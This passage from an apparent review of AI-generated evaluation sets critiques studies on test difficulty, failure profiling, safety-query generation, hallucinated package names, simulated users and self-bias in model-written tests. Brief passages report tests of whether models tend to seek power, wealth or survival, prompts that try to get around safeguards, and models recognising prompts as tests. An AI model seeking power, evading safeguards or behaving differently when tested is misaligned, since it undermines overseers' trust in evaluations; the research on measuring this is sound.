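The tester can find out by writing new questions on the worst topic. If the first result was luck, the model will average 80% on them, and the chance that it scores 68% or less on 50 new questions is only about 3%. The first 50 answers shouldn't count towards the new score, because the tester chose the topic for their low score. Including them would give an expected score of 74% even if the first result was luck, and that still looks like a weakness.

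Fifty new questions may be too few to measure a smaller gap. With 200, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a true accuracy of 68% and one of 80%. AutoBencher's final sets of 300 to 500 questions are large enough for this.

A new sample corrects for chance but not for mistakes the generator repeats on a topic, so someone still has to check the reference answers.

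### From single errors to a profile

Once a tester has many reliable failures, the next step is to find what they have in common. Saban's FailureScope, published in June 2026, groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. If the same models fail two tasks and the others pass both, the tasks may depend on the same ability even if their subjects differ.

Saban took 2,664 tasks from six existing test sets, collected results for 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. The program represented each task by its 18 passes and failures, replaced any missing result with that model's average, and gave a small weight to the task's wording. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tasks into 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each group after reading five examples. Most groups contained tasks from more than one test set.

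To see whether these groups help with a new model, Saban left out one model at a time and rebuilt the groups from the other 17. The program then used a small sample of the left-out model's results to rank the groups from that model's weakest to its strongest. Saban compared this ranking with one based on all of the model's results.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Guessing would put half of all pairs of groups in the right order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.33 means that two thirds of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.81 means that about 90% are.

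| Tasks used | Random choice | Spread across test sets | Spread across FailureScope's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Ten tasks give only a rough profile, and the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.11 to 0.55. Fifty tasks give a much better one. With 100 or more, spreading the tasks across the original test sets works about as well as using the groups, so the groups are mainly useful when testing is expensive.

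Saban attributes the advantage at ten tasks to a rule that takes at least three tasks from every group. But three tasks from each of 25 groups would require 75 tasks, so the rule can't work as described with ten or even 50.

A more serious problem is that some of the pass and fail results are very hard to believe. According to Saban's figures, all four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU and 453 of 500 from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Yet the best model in AutoBencher's 2024 comparison missed only about 10% of MMLU's history questions. In the business governance group, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%.

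The most likely explanation is faulty scoring, perhaps by a program that couldn't find the chosen answer in the newer models' replies. Saban's results for the older open models came from a public leaderboard, which had scored them separately. The 809 suspicious tasks make up almost two thirds of the grouped tasks, so some groups may reflect scoring failures rather than weaknesses in the models.

Leaving out one model at a time wouldn't reveal a scoring fault that affects both the left-out model and others in the comparison. The groups would still correctly predict which of its answers are marked wrong, even if those answers were right.

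Group names can also mislead. In a check on an earlier version with 15 groups, a second model judged that only 55% of the sampled tasks matched their group's name. The figure was 93% for arithmetic groups but 30% for the parts of the largest group. A developer who reads "abstract algebra" in a weakness profile should look at the tasks in that group before acting on it.

GPT-5.4 also generated new tasks aimed at the groups, and 1,203 of its 2,424 attempts passed validation. If a group came from a scoring fault, tasks based on it would direct testing or training towards a weakness the model may not have.

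## Are generated test sets as hard as human-written ones?

Generated test sets have been easier than human-written ones in some comparisons and harder in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the human writers were trying to do, what the generator was given, and what counted as a failure.

A tester has to check separately how hard a generated test set is, whether it ranks models correctly, and how closely it resembles real use. An easy set may still rank models in the right order, while the questions in a hard set may be ones that nobody asks.

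### The model-written evaluations of 2022

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on a model's own inclinations, such as whether it tends to seek power, wealth or survival. People wrote about a third of the questions and a model wrote the rest, so later researchers could compare the two.

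The generator was an early internal version of Anthropic's Claude. Its prompt described an inclination and included examples written by the researchers. The generator wrote one question per call, and a separate call labeled the answer that showed the inclination. Crowdworkers then spot-checked the results.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post from a research training programme, compared human-written questions with generated ones. The share of answers showing an inclination, such as power-seeking, differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones.

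Faults in the generated questions may explain some of this. Some answer choices included a hint such as "(CORRECT)", some records had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The post reports that the answer keys for power and wealth were inverted. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the true figure would be 12%, and Haiku would look less power-seeking on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The post doesn't say whether its comparison corrected the key.

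With a newer generator, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only when the prompts also steered the generator towards the topics of the human-written questions. So part of the original gap probably came from the choice of topics.

GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, gave the human-written questions an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the original generated ones 8.1, so the human-written questions weren't clearly better. The scores partly reflect the researchers' preferences, because the scoring rules favoured questions that put the model in a realistic situation over questions that asked it directly what it wanted.

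The episode shows that changing the writer of a test's questions can change its apparent results. It can't show which questions are harder, because questions about a model's inclinations have no correct answers.

### Recreating two reading tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared two human-written tests with versions recreated by GPT-4 Turbo. Both tests are based on Wikipedia passages, and their questions have correct answers. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement, such as "adult manatees lack premolars", and DROP's questions require counting, comparing or arithmetic.

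Both tests also include edited versions of the passages or questions. An edit might change what a sentence negates or add a step to a calculation. A model is consistent if it answers every version correctly, which is harder to do by guessing.

Instructions written for crowdworkers worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo produce eight questions per passage, used further calls to filter them, and kept the first question that passed. One researcher checked 16 questions after each major change.

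| Change to the procedure | Valid CondaQA questions | Valid DROP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' instructions | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| New prompt | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Several questions per passage, with filters | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| More filters | 81.2% | 43.8% |
| Examples of types of reasoning | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Filter for questions that need outside knowledge | – | 100% |
| Best version, checked on 114 or 115 questions | 72.8% | 88.7% |

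The examples of reasoning types greatly improved the DROP questions but made the CondaQA ones much worse, so the researchers left them out of the CondaQA prompt. A prompt that works for one test may need rewriting for another.

Small samples also made the prompts look better than they were. A prompt that succeeds 88.7% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing 16 valid questions out of 16, and the researchers had picked the best of several prompts.

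Sixteen researchers and doctoral students then judged whether a generated or a human-written question better met the test's guidelines, without knowing which was which. Gill and colleagues report that the annotators generally preferred the generated material, but for questions the margin was tiny. Based on the reported percentages, annotators chose the generated question 11 times and the human-written one ten times among 31 CondaQA pairs, and eight and six times among 32 DROP pairs. The rest were ties. For edits that added a step to a DROP question, annotators preferred the human version 11 times and the generated one six times.

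The generated questions did better when the researchers counted only pairs in which both the annotator and an author judged the generated question valid. But this filter removed faulty generated questions without removing faulty human-written ones. The two kinds of question probably followed the guidelines about equally well.

### How much easier were the generated questions?

Five models then answered the questions in both versions. The generated questions had to pass another check, which required at least two of three paid annotators to agree on the answer. DROP scores measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

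| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, although Llama 3.3 gained only 0.4 points on CondaQA. Llama was much less consistent on the generated CondaQA material, answering a question correctly for all four versions of a passage 36.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% on the human-written material.

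One pair of published questions suggests why the generated ones were easier. Both are about a passage describing a faint star more than one degree from the south celestial pole. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree. To answer, a model has to combine the star's faintness with its distance from the pole. The generated question is whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which a model could answer without reading the passage. Human-written CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18 for the generated ones.

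The large gap on DROP is probably misleading because the human-written sample was unusually difficult. It consisted of questions for which an earlier group had written harder versions. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on this sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote were therefore about as hard for GPT-4o as ordinary DROP questions. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote them without the help of a filter, whereas DROP's human writers could use only questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, failed to answer.

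The CondaQA gap is smaller but held up better when the researchers repeated the test with a separate chat for each passage. The five models averaged 72.2% on human-written questions and 81.4% on generated ones. Llama was again the exception, scoring slightly lower on the generated questions.

The models' ranking changed too. GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones, and Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. Their repeat of the test weakens this evidence, because GPT-4o came second on the human-written questions and Qwen moved from last to first. All five models answered between 47 and 49 of the 59 generated questions correctly, so this generated test was too easy and too short to rank them. A longer one might have put them in the same order as the human-written test.

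Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tests and one generator, and that other prompts might have worked better. They also suspect that breaking question writing into small steps made the questions more valid but easier. Their prompts didn't ask for questions that models would fail, and aiming for difficulty would have required many more rounds of checking and paid answers.

### NodeSyn's search for failures

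Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, did aim for failures, in two sensitive subjects: medical advice and self-harm. Their pipeline, developed at Google, has three steps:

1. It builds a taxonomy with three levels. A model drafts the top two, which experts correct, and a second model adds the third. The researchers trained and tested the second model on 2,576 examples from experts.
2. A model with access to Google Search looks for published papers and reports on each topic, and extracts the occupations, social groups and countries they discuss.
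3. The generator receives a topic, a group of people and a purpose such as seeking advice, and writes queries that reflect those people's concerns.

In a blind review, experts rated 88% of the trained model's taxonomy entries as accurate, compared with 60% before training. The grounding in published sources may have been looser than the general description suggests. The search prompt printed for the two test sets includes an instruction to find three groups of people likely to ask about a topic, but doesn't require a paper or report.

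Four unnamed commercial models answered NodeSyn's queries, human-written queries from earlier datasets, and "generic" queries that a model wrote without a taxonomy. Another model judged the responses. The table shows the failure rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Subject and model | Human-written | Generic generated | NodeSyn, two levels | NodeSyn, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, model A | 20% | 9% | 24% | 27% |
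| Medical advice, model B | 32% | 5% | 26% | 32% |
| Medical advice, model C | 18% | 7% | 27% | 31% |
| Medical advice, model D | 25% | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| Self-harm, model A | 16% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Self-harm, model B | 9% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Self-harm, model C | 2% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Self-harm, model D | 5% | 2% | 10% | 15% |

The full three-level version produced the highest failure rate in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. For model B in medicine, the rate was 32.29% for NodeSyn and 31.80% for the human-written queries. Those percentages fit 93 failures in 288 queries and 69 in 217, so the difference could easily be chance.

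Adding the third level raised the average failure rate from 24.86% to 29.78% in medicine and from 13.76% to 16.47% in self-harm. The researchers calculated that increases this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the third level made no difference. But they pooled four models' responses to the same queries. If a few queries happened to be difficult for all four models, the calculation would count that coincidence four times, so the increases are less certain than the calculation suggests.

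Reviewers checked 700 of the automatic ratings and found 60 errors, or 8.57%. Such errors matter most where failures are rare. Rashid and colleagues report the largest advantage over human-written queries for model C in self-harm, where the failure rate was 9.89% on generated queries and 1.93% on human-written ones, a fivefold difference. The lower rate is well below the automatic judge's error rate, so the true ratio could be quite different.

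### Was a failure a wrong answer?

In the medical test, a response failed if it offered information or advice without disclosing that the model was an AI or couldn't give medical advice. Accuracy didn't affect the result, so a response that recommended a dangerous dose passed if it included a disclaimer. The medical results therefore measure how often models leave out a disclaimer, not how much medicine they know.

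Whether a disclaimer is needed also depends on who is asking. Malpractice liability and emergency medical protocols were among the topics with the most failures, but a hospital manager who asks about liability may not need a reminder that the model isn't a doctor. The third level of the taxonomy makes queries more specialised, which could lead to fewer disclaimers even if the answers are just as good.

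The self-harm test was closer to measuring harm. A response could fail by encouraging or explaining dangerous behaviour, giving too much detail, or not directing the user to help. But three independent safety classifiers flagged only 0.56%, 1.44% and 4.21% of the responses to NodeSyn's queries, while the judge failed 16.47% of them on average. Rashid and colleagues see this as a weakness in the classifiers. Many of the failures may instead have been omissions, such as a missing helpline number, which a classifier that looks for dangerous content would not flag. All three classifiers flagged responses to NodeSyn's queries at least twice as often as responses to the human-written ones, which supports the finding that NodeSyn's queries were riskier.

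The human-written queries don't seem to have been a hard test for these failures. The self-harm queries came from a 2021 paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, where people presumably aren't trying to expose a chatbot's faults. One of the two medical sources was a toolbox for finding biases and harms to health equity, so its questions may have been designed to provoke failures of that kind rather than missing disclaimers.

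The generic queries, however, were openly adversarial. The generator's instructions for the medical ones required urgency and an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. Developers train their models to handle such attempts, which may explain why these queries rarely caused failures. NodeSyn's final prompt asks only for queries that reflect the users' concerns and language. The comparison suggests that subtle, specific queries cause more failures than obvious attacks, but it doesn't show that a generator is better than people at finding the same failures.

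### A failure that needs no judge

Some failures are easier to verify. When a model writes code, it sometimes tells the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish malware under that name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, recommended nonexistent packages. A program checked the names against the public registries of Python and JavaScript packages, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

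The five models answered 20,163 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and 19,806 generated questions, all collected for an earlier study. In the two generated sets, 4.8% and 5.4% of the packages they named did not exist, compared with 2.3% and 3.1% in the two Stack Overflow sets. Each model did worse on both generated sets than on either Stack Overflow set.

This is good evidence that the generated questions produced more errors, but the reason is less clear. The models may have seen the Stack Overflow questions and their answers during training. The generated questions may also have called for more obscure packages.

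### Why the results disagree

CondaQA's and DROP's writers were asked to write difficult questions, and the generated versions were easier than the human-written samples. Stack Overflow users wanted help with their code, and a generated set produced more errors than their questions did. The same probably applies to the forum material in the NodeSyn comparison. A generated set can be harder than questions people ask for their own purposes but easier than a test people write to challenge a model.

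A generated test set's difficulty also depends on what it is designed to do. GPT-4 Turbo's test items were meant to follow the guidelines of two existing tests, while NodeSyn's researchers chose topics and users to expose particular failures. AutoBencher also searched for topics on which models were weak, and its questions were harder than MMLU's.

The target's access to the source may also affect how hard a generated test is. In the reading tests, the target model saw the same passage as the generator, so it had everything it needed to work out the answer. AutoBencher's generator worked from Wikipedia articles that its targets couldn't see.

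### Real users ask shorter and vaguer questions

Ordinary questions can be harder than generated ones even though nobody meant them to be difficult. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found this when testing a university chatbot that searches web pages and documents before answering. They compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from them with 322 questions from a student survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and might be as short as "Timetable?"

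The students also asked about different subjects from those in the generated set. Class schedules made up 27% of their questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar was the source for a quarter of the student questions that the researchers could match to a page, but the generated set had no questions in that category. Generating more questions mostly covered more documents rather than more of the subjects students asked about.

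The right page appeared among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions, depending on the search method. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have found the right page for 55% of the students' questions.

Even those figures leave out almost half of the students' questions. The researchers couldn't match 157 of the 322 to a single page, because the answer depended on live data or the student's circumstances, or because the question was too ambiguous. In those cases, a good chatbot would ask for details or refer the student elsewhere. The generated test couldn't show whether the chatbot would do this, because every generated question came from a document that contained the answer.

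A developer who relied on the generated questions would also have chosen the wrong search method for the chatbot. A combination of keyword search and search by meaning did best on those questions, but it was no more accurate than the alternatives on the students' questions and took about eight times as long as the fastest one.

The comparison covered one chatbot at one faculty, and the generator used its default settings. The students' questions came from a survey because the chatbot had no users yet, and people may phrase a question differently in a survey than in a chat.

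### Comparisons with logged conversations

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used logged conversations instead in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took samples of 5,000 coding and writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A model inferred each user's goal, and 24 simulated users then pursued the same goals in new conversations.

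The researchers compared the behaviour of real and simulated users rather than their topics. A model described how each user made requests, gave background information, responded to the assistant and so on. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

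Two samples of real users with similar goals diverged from each other by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulated user for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, diverged from real users by 0.246. For writing, the closest was a small model trained to imitate users, at 0.411, though its training on WildChat may have given it an advantage. The next closest scored 0.466.

Simulated users came fairly close to real ones in the kinds of request they made and the background they gave, but differed more in style and in how they carried on the conversation. A test made of single prompts might therefore be more realistic than these overall figures suggest. But the simulated users worked from real people's goals, whereas a generator that starts from a topic list has to invent its own. The study measured only how closely simulated users resembled real ones, so it can't show whether they cause more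 or fewer failures.

Generated prompts can be both realistic and good at exposing failures. *PQR* compares five ways of generating shopping questions with real shoppers' questions about similar products. Judges rated the real questions 4.51 out of 5 for realism. The two methods with the most realistic questions (3.81 and 3.66) drew unhelpful answers 46% and 56% of the time, compared with 33% and 32% for the two least realistic (2.31 and 1.83). The paper gives no failure rate for the real questions, so we don't know whether any generated set was harder than what real shoppers ask.

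### Measuring how often failures happen

A generated test can find a failure without showing how often users will encounter it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts can all be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as tests. A prompt written by a person is therefore not necessarily realistic.

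OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to estimate a model's failure rate before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's response and has the new model write its own. The share of bad responses is an estimate of how often the new model will fail in use, which OpenAI can check against real conversations after release. The method needs a large store of private conversations, which most outside testers don't have. It may also miss rare failures, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* still recommends traditional tests for those.

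Testers can also combine sources. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that contains real questions mostly in their original wording, expert-written questions about situations that users rarely raise, and generated questions that fill gaps or vary one detail at a time. About 65% of the set stays the same between rounds of testing so that testers can track changes over time, and they update the rest as the subject changes. If testers record where each question came from, they can report failure rates separately for real questions and for questions chosen to be difficult.

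## Can a model write questions about what it does not know?

A generator can write questions only about things it can describe, so its questions may leave out what it does not know. If the model being tested is the generator itself or a closely related model, the test could miss the gaps the tester is looking for.

The usual reply is that writing a hard question can be easier than answering it. A person can ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers without being able to work it out in their head. A writer can even know the answer to a question they couldn't have solved, if they multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the result.

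Which argument is right depends on the kind of gap in the model's knowledge. If the topic is the rivers of Bolivia, a generator whose training data never mentioned a particular river can't write a question about it. If it can produce the river's name but not its length, it can write a question about the length but can't supply a reference answer. If it has learned a wrong length, it will write that length as the reference answer, give it again when tested, and be marked correct.

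### Writing a question to fit an answer

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) directly compared how well models write questions and how well they answer them. They collected 3,443 trivia and arithmetic question-answer pairs and gave 16 models two tasks. In one, the model had to answer the question. In the other, called reverse question answering, it was given the answer and had to write a one-sentence question with only that answer. GPT-4o judged the written questions and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

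When the answer was a number, the models were much worse at writing a question for it than at answering questions. For whole numbers from 100 to 999, Command R and Llama 3 were more than 80 percentage points less accurate at writing questions than at answering them. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?", whose answer is 77. When the answer was a name or other text, the models were slightly better at writing than at answering in 31 of 32 comparisons.

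Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures with numbers. When GPT-4 received its own question about primes, it correctly answered 77. Claude 3 Opus wrote an invalid question and then answered it correctly in 33% of cases. For the answer "127 countries", it asked how many United Nations members have no veto in the Security Council, then correctly answered 188.

Any number can be the answer to an easy question, such as "What is 487 plus 1?" for 488, but the models often wrote complicated ones. In the samples that Balepur and colleagues read, the invalid questions typically needed several steps, while the valid ones needed a single calculation or fact. Asking for harder questions may therefore lead a model to write more invalid ones. Letting GPT-4 reason first raised its accuracy at writing questions by about 15 points, but this was still well below its accuracy at answering them.

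Some invalid questions had no answer. Claude 3 Opus wrote a question about how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022, but he was still alive. In a small sample of GPT-4's failed questions about numerical facts, nearly 60% were unanswerable.

The generator's task is easier in most pipelines than in this experiment, because it chooses the answer as well as the question. These pipelines can also catch many of these errors by having the model answer its own question, as Answer-Consistency does.

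### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce expert-looking text without understanding it as well as a person who could write it. They hypothesised that if a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the person will be clearly better at recognising good answers or answering questions about them.

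The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. Each model wrote answers, which crowdworkers judged, and also tried to pick the correct answer from a list. On ten datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the correct one, and on seven of those this was true of both models.

When choosing among summaries of a news article, GPT-4 picked the correct one every time if the wrong ones summarized other articles, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. The low score may partly reflect a bias toward its own style, because GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries and people had written the correct ones.

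The models also made mistakes about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house and then replied that one of them, an architect, had sketched it once. A generator that writes a reading passage could make the same kind of mistake in the reference answers.

The pattern reversed for tasks with precise rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a text followed the rules than at writing one that did. Both models are long out of date, and neither task involved writing test questions.

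### Current models as puzzle writers

More recent models have written problems for one another. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compete in pairs. Each puzzle was a short Python program, and the solver had to find an input that made it return True. The model that wrote the puzzle also had to supply a solution, which the researchers checked by running the program.

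The author's own solution failed for 28.2% of the puzzles, and the opponent solved another 55.6%. The remaining puzzles, about 16%, were valid and the opponent failed to solve them. Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is much harder than solving them, but part of that difference comes from the scoring. An author wins only when the opponent fails, so authors must usually lose if solvers usually succeed.

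Models also tried to solve their own puzzles again without their notes, which is a better test of the original objection. For 5% of the valid puzzles, neither the author nor the opponent found a solution. A model can therefore write a problem that has a verified answer but that it can't solve from scratch, though the strongest authors wrote most of these puzzles. Cryptography puzzles were among the hardest, probably because it is much easier to scramble a message than to unscramble it.

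In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the best solver isn't necessarily the best author. Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems for the others. GPT-5.4 was the strongest solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which the other models solved 62.9% of the time on average. Of all the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them.

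The writing procedure strongly affected the solvers' error rate. When four of the strongest authors wrote problems in one step, the rate was 5.1%. It rose to 9.5% when the authors first wrote themselves a prompt, and to 25.0% when they also revised the problem to make it harder.

These contests can still miss a mistake that all the models share. In *MathDuels*, GPT-5.4 checked a problem only if at least one solver disagreed with the author's answer. If the author and every solver made the same error, the problem would count as an easy one that they all got right.

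### Measuring self-bias

Even a test without wrong answers can favour the model that wrote it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage, called self-bias, in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded all three translations of it from 1 to 6.

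The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. The self-bias of model A is:

bias(A) = A's average rank on its own test − the mean of A's average ranks on the other models' tests

A negative self-bias means the model ranks better on its own test than on the others. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own test, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. The mean of the last two is 1.673, so Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

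| Model being ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own test, so a developer who used any one of these tests to choose a translator would have chosen the model that made that test.

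The formula treats the other models' tests as a fair standard, which they aren't. If Gemini and GPT both favour themselves, Claude will rank lower on their tests, and the formula will count some of that drop as Claude's self-bias. The numbers show that models tend to rank higher on their own tests, but they can't show exactly how much each model's bias contributes.

To separate writing from grading, the researchers also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic system unrelated to the three models. In another experiment, the models graded translations of human-written texts.

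| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. For all three models, writing and grading together gave significantly more bias than writing alone, but only Claude's combined bias was larger than its bias from grading alone. The grading experiment used different texts, so that second comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the two biases add together.

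### Why would a model's own texts suit it?

One proposed cause is that a model avoids texts it would translate badly. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with the text, which may have encouraged it to choose something it could translate. When the models wrote only the text, the translations got worse. On MetricX-QE, where lower is better, Gemini's score for Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49. The change was much smaller for GPT (4.76 to 5.33) and Claude (3.89 to 4.07).

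These scores show that the texts became harder to translate, but not that the earlier ones were especially easy for the models that wrote them, since simple texts would be easier for every translator. Gemini's large change may also have come from faulty writing, because many of the texts it wrote without a translation repeated the same words over and over.

The other proposed cause is that each model writes in its own style and handles that style better than other models do. Self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude in Bemba. The researchers also compared each text with the five most similar texts by the same model and by each of the others. Texts by the same model overlapped more, even though they were about different topics. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 out of 100 for overlap in short sequences of letters with each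 other, and about 32 with the other models' texts.

The most extreme example of a model's style was a malfunction in which the model got stuck repeating phrases. This happened in about 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara, 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, but Gemini translated it as a normal sentence about mobile phones. Gemini was somewhat better than the other two at removing such repetition from its own texts. This can't explain Claude's self-bias, which seems to have come mostly from grading.

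Selecting more varied texts gives the best evidence that style matters. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 that most resembled its other texts and the 50 that least resembled them. With MetricX-QE as the judge, the bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. Claude's went from −0.205 to 0.045. The paper calls Claude's improvement more modest, but its table shows that Claude improved the most.

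### Does self-bias matter in English?

Most of this evidence comes from languages in which the models write poorly. When they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. All the models wrote varied English texts, so each model's texts were less distinctive.

Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chat, using prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena. Here the models wrote the prompts and graded the replies, without human votes.

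| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, but this is true only of Gemini and Claude. GPT's self-bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so writing in a widely used language does not reliably remove it.

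The researchers focused on less-resourced languages because the models' translations from languages such as Chinese got nearly perfect grades. On Gemini's Chinese test, the three models averaged 6.000, 5.998 and 5.998 out of 6. A test can't show much bias when every model scores near the maximum, so the small bias values may reflect the easy texts more than the models' fairness. Harder texts in English or Chinese might show more bias.

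Self-bias also matters less when a strong model tests much weaker ones. For Bemba, all three generators ranked the three open models in the same order: Gemma 3, Mistral Large, then Qwen3.

### Silencer and the wrong answers

The first study used translation, which has no single correct answer, so it couldn't measure what happens when a generator's reference answers are wrong. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions written by seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

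Their measure has the opposite sign, so positive values mean self-preference. They divided a model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test, which corrects for how hard the test is. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written one. If a model scores 10% above the group average on its own test and matches the average on the human-written test, its self-bias is 0.10.

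The researchers then let the model supply only one part of the test at a time. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of the human annotators where checking everything by hand was impractical.

| What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
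| Only the reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The reference answers account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% on knowledge questions. The parts must overlap, because they add up to more than the whole, but wrong answers are clearly the main problem.

A model's answers to the same question tend to match each other even when it is guessing. Suppose it answers 12 in 70% of its attempts and 18 in the other 30%. Two attempts will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If another model has the opposite preference, the two models will match only 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The first model therefore scores higher when it supplies the reference answer than when the other model does, whichever answer is correct.

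Some models showed the opposite bias and did relatively worse on generated tests than on human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues suspected that these models had seen the human-written tests in training, which would raise their scores there. A detection method called ConStat supported this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in the knowledge questions. But ConStat flags models that do better on a human-written test than their results on synthetic tests would predict. That is nearly the same pattern that Yuan and colleagues were trying to explain, so the ConStat result isn't independent confirmation.

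### How well does Silencer's remedy work?

Silencer combines several generators in four steps:

1. Each generator sees the topics and other features that all the generators proposed, and merges them into its own list.
2. The generators reword one another's questions.
3. Each generator reads all the models' answers to its questions and reconsiders its reference answers.
4. The program mixes the tests, taking more questions from those whose results agree with the mixture as a whole. It recalculates the shares until they settle.

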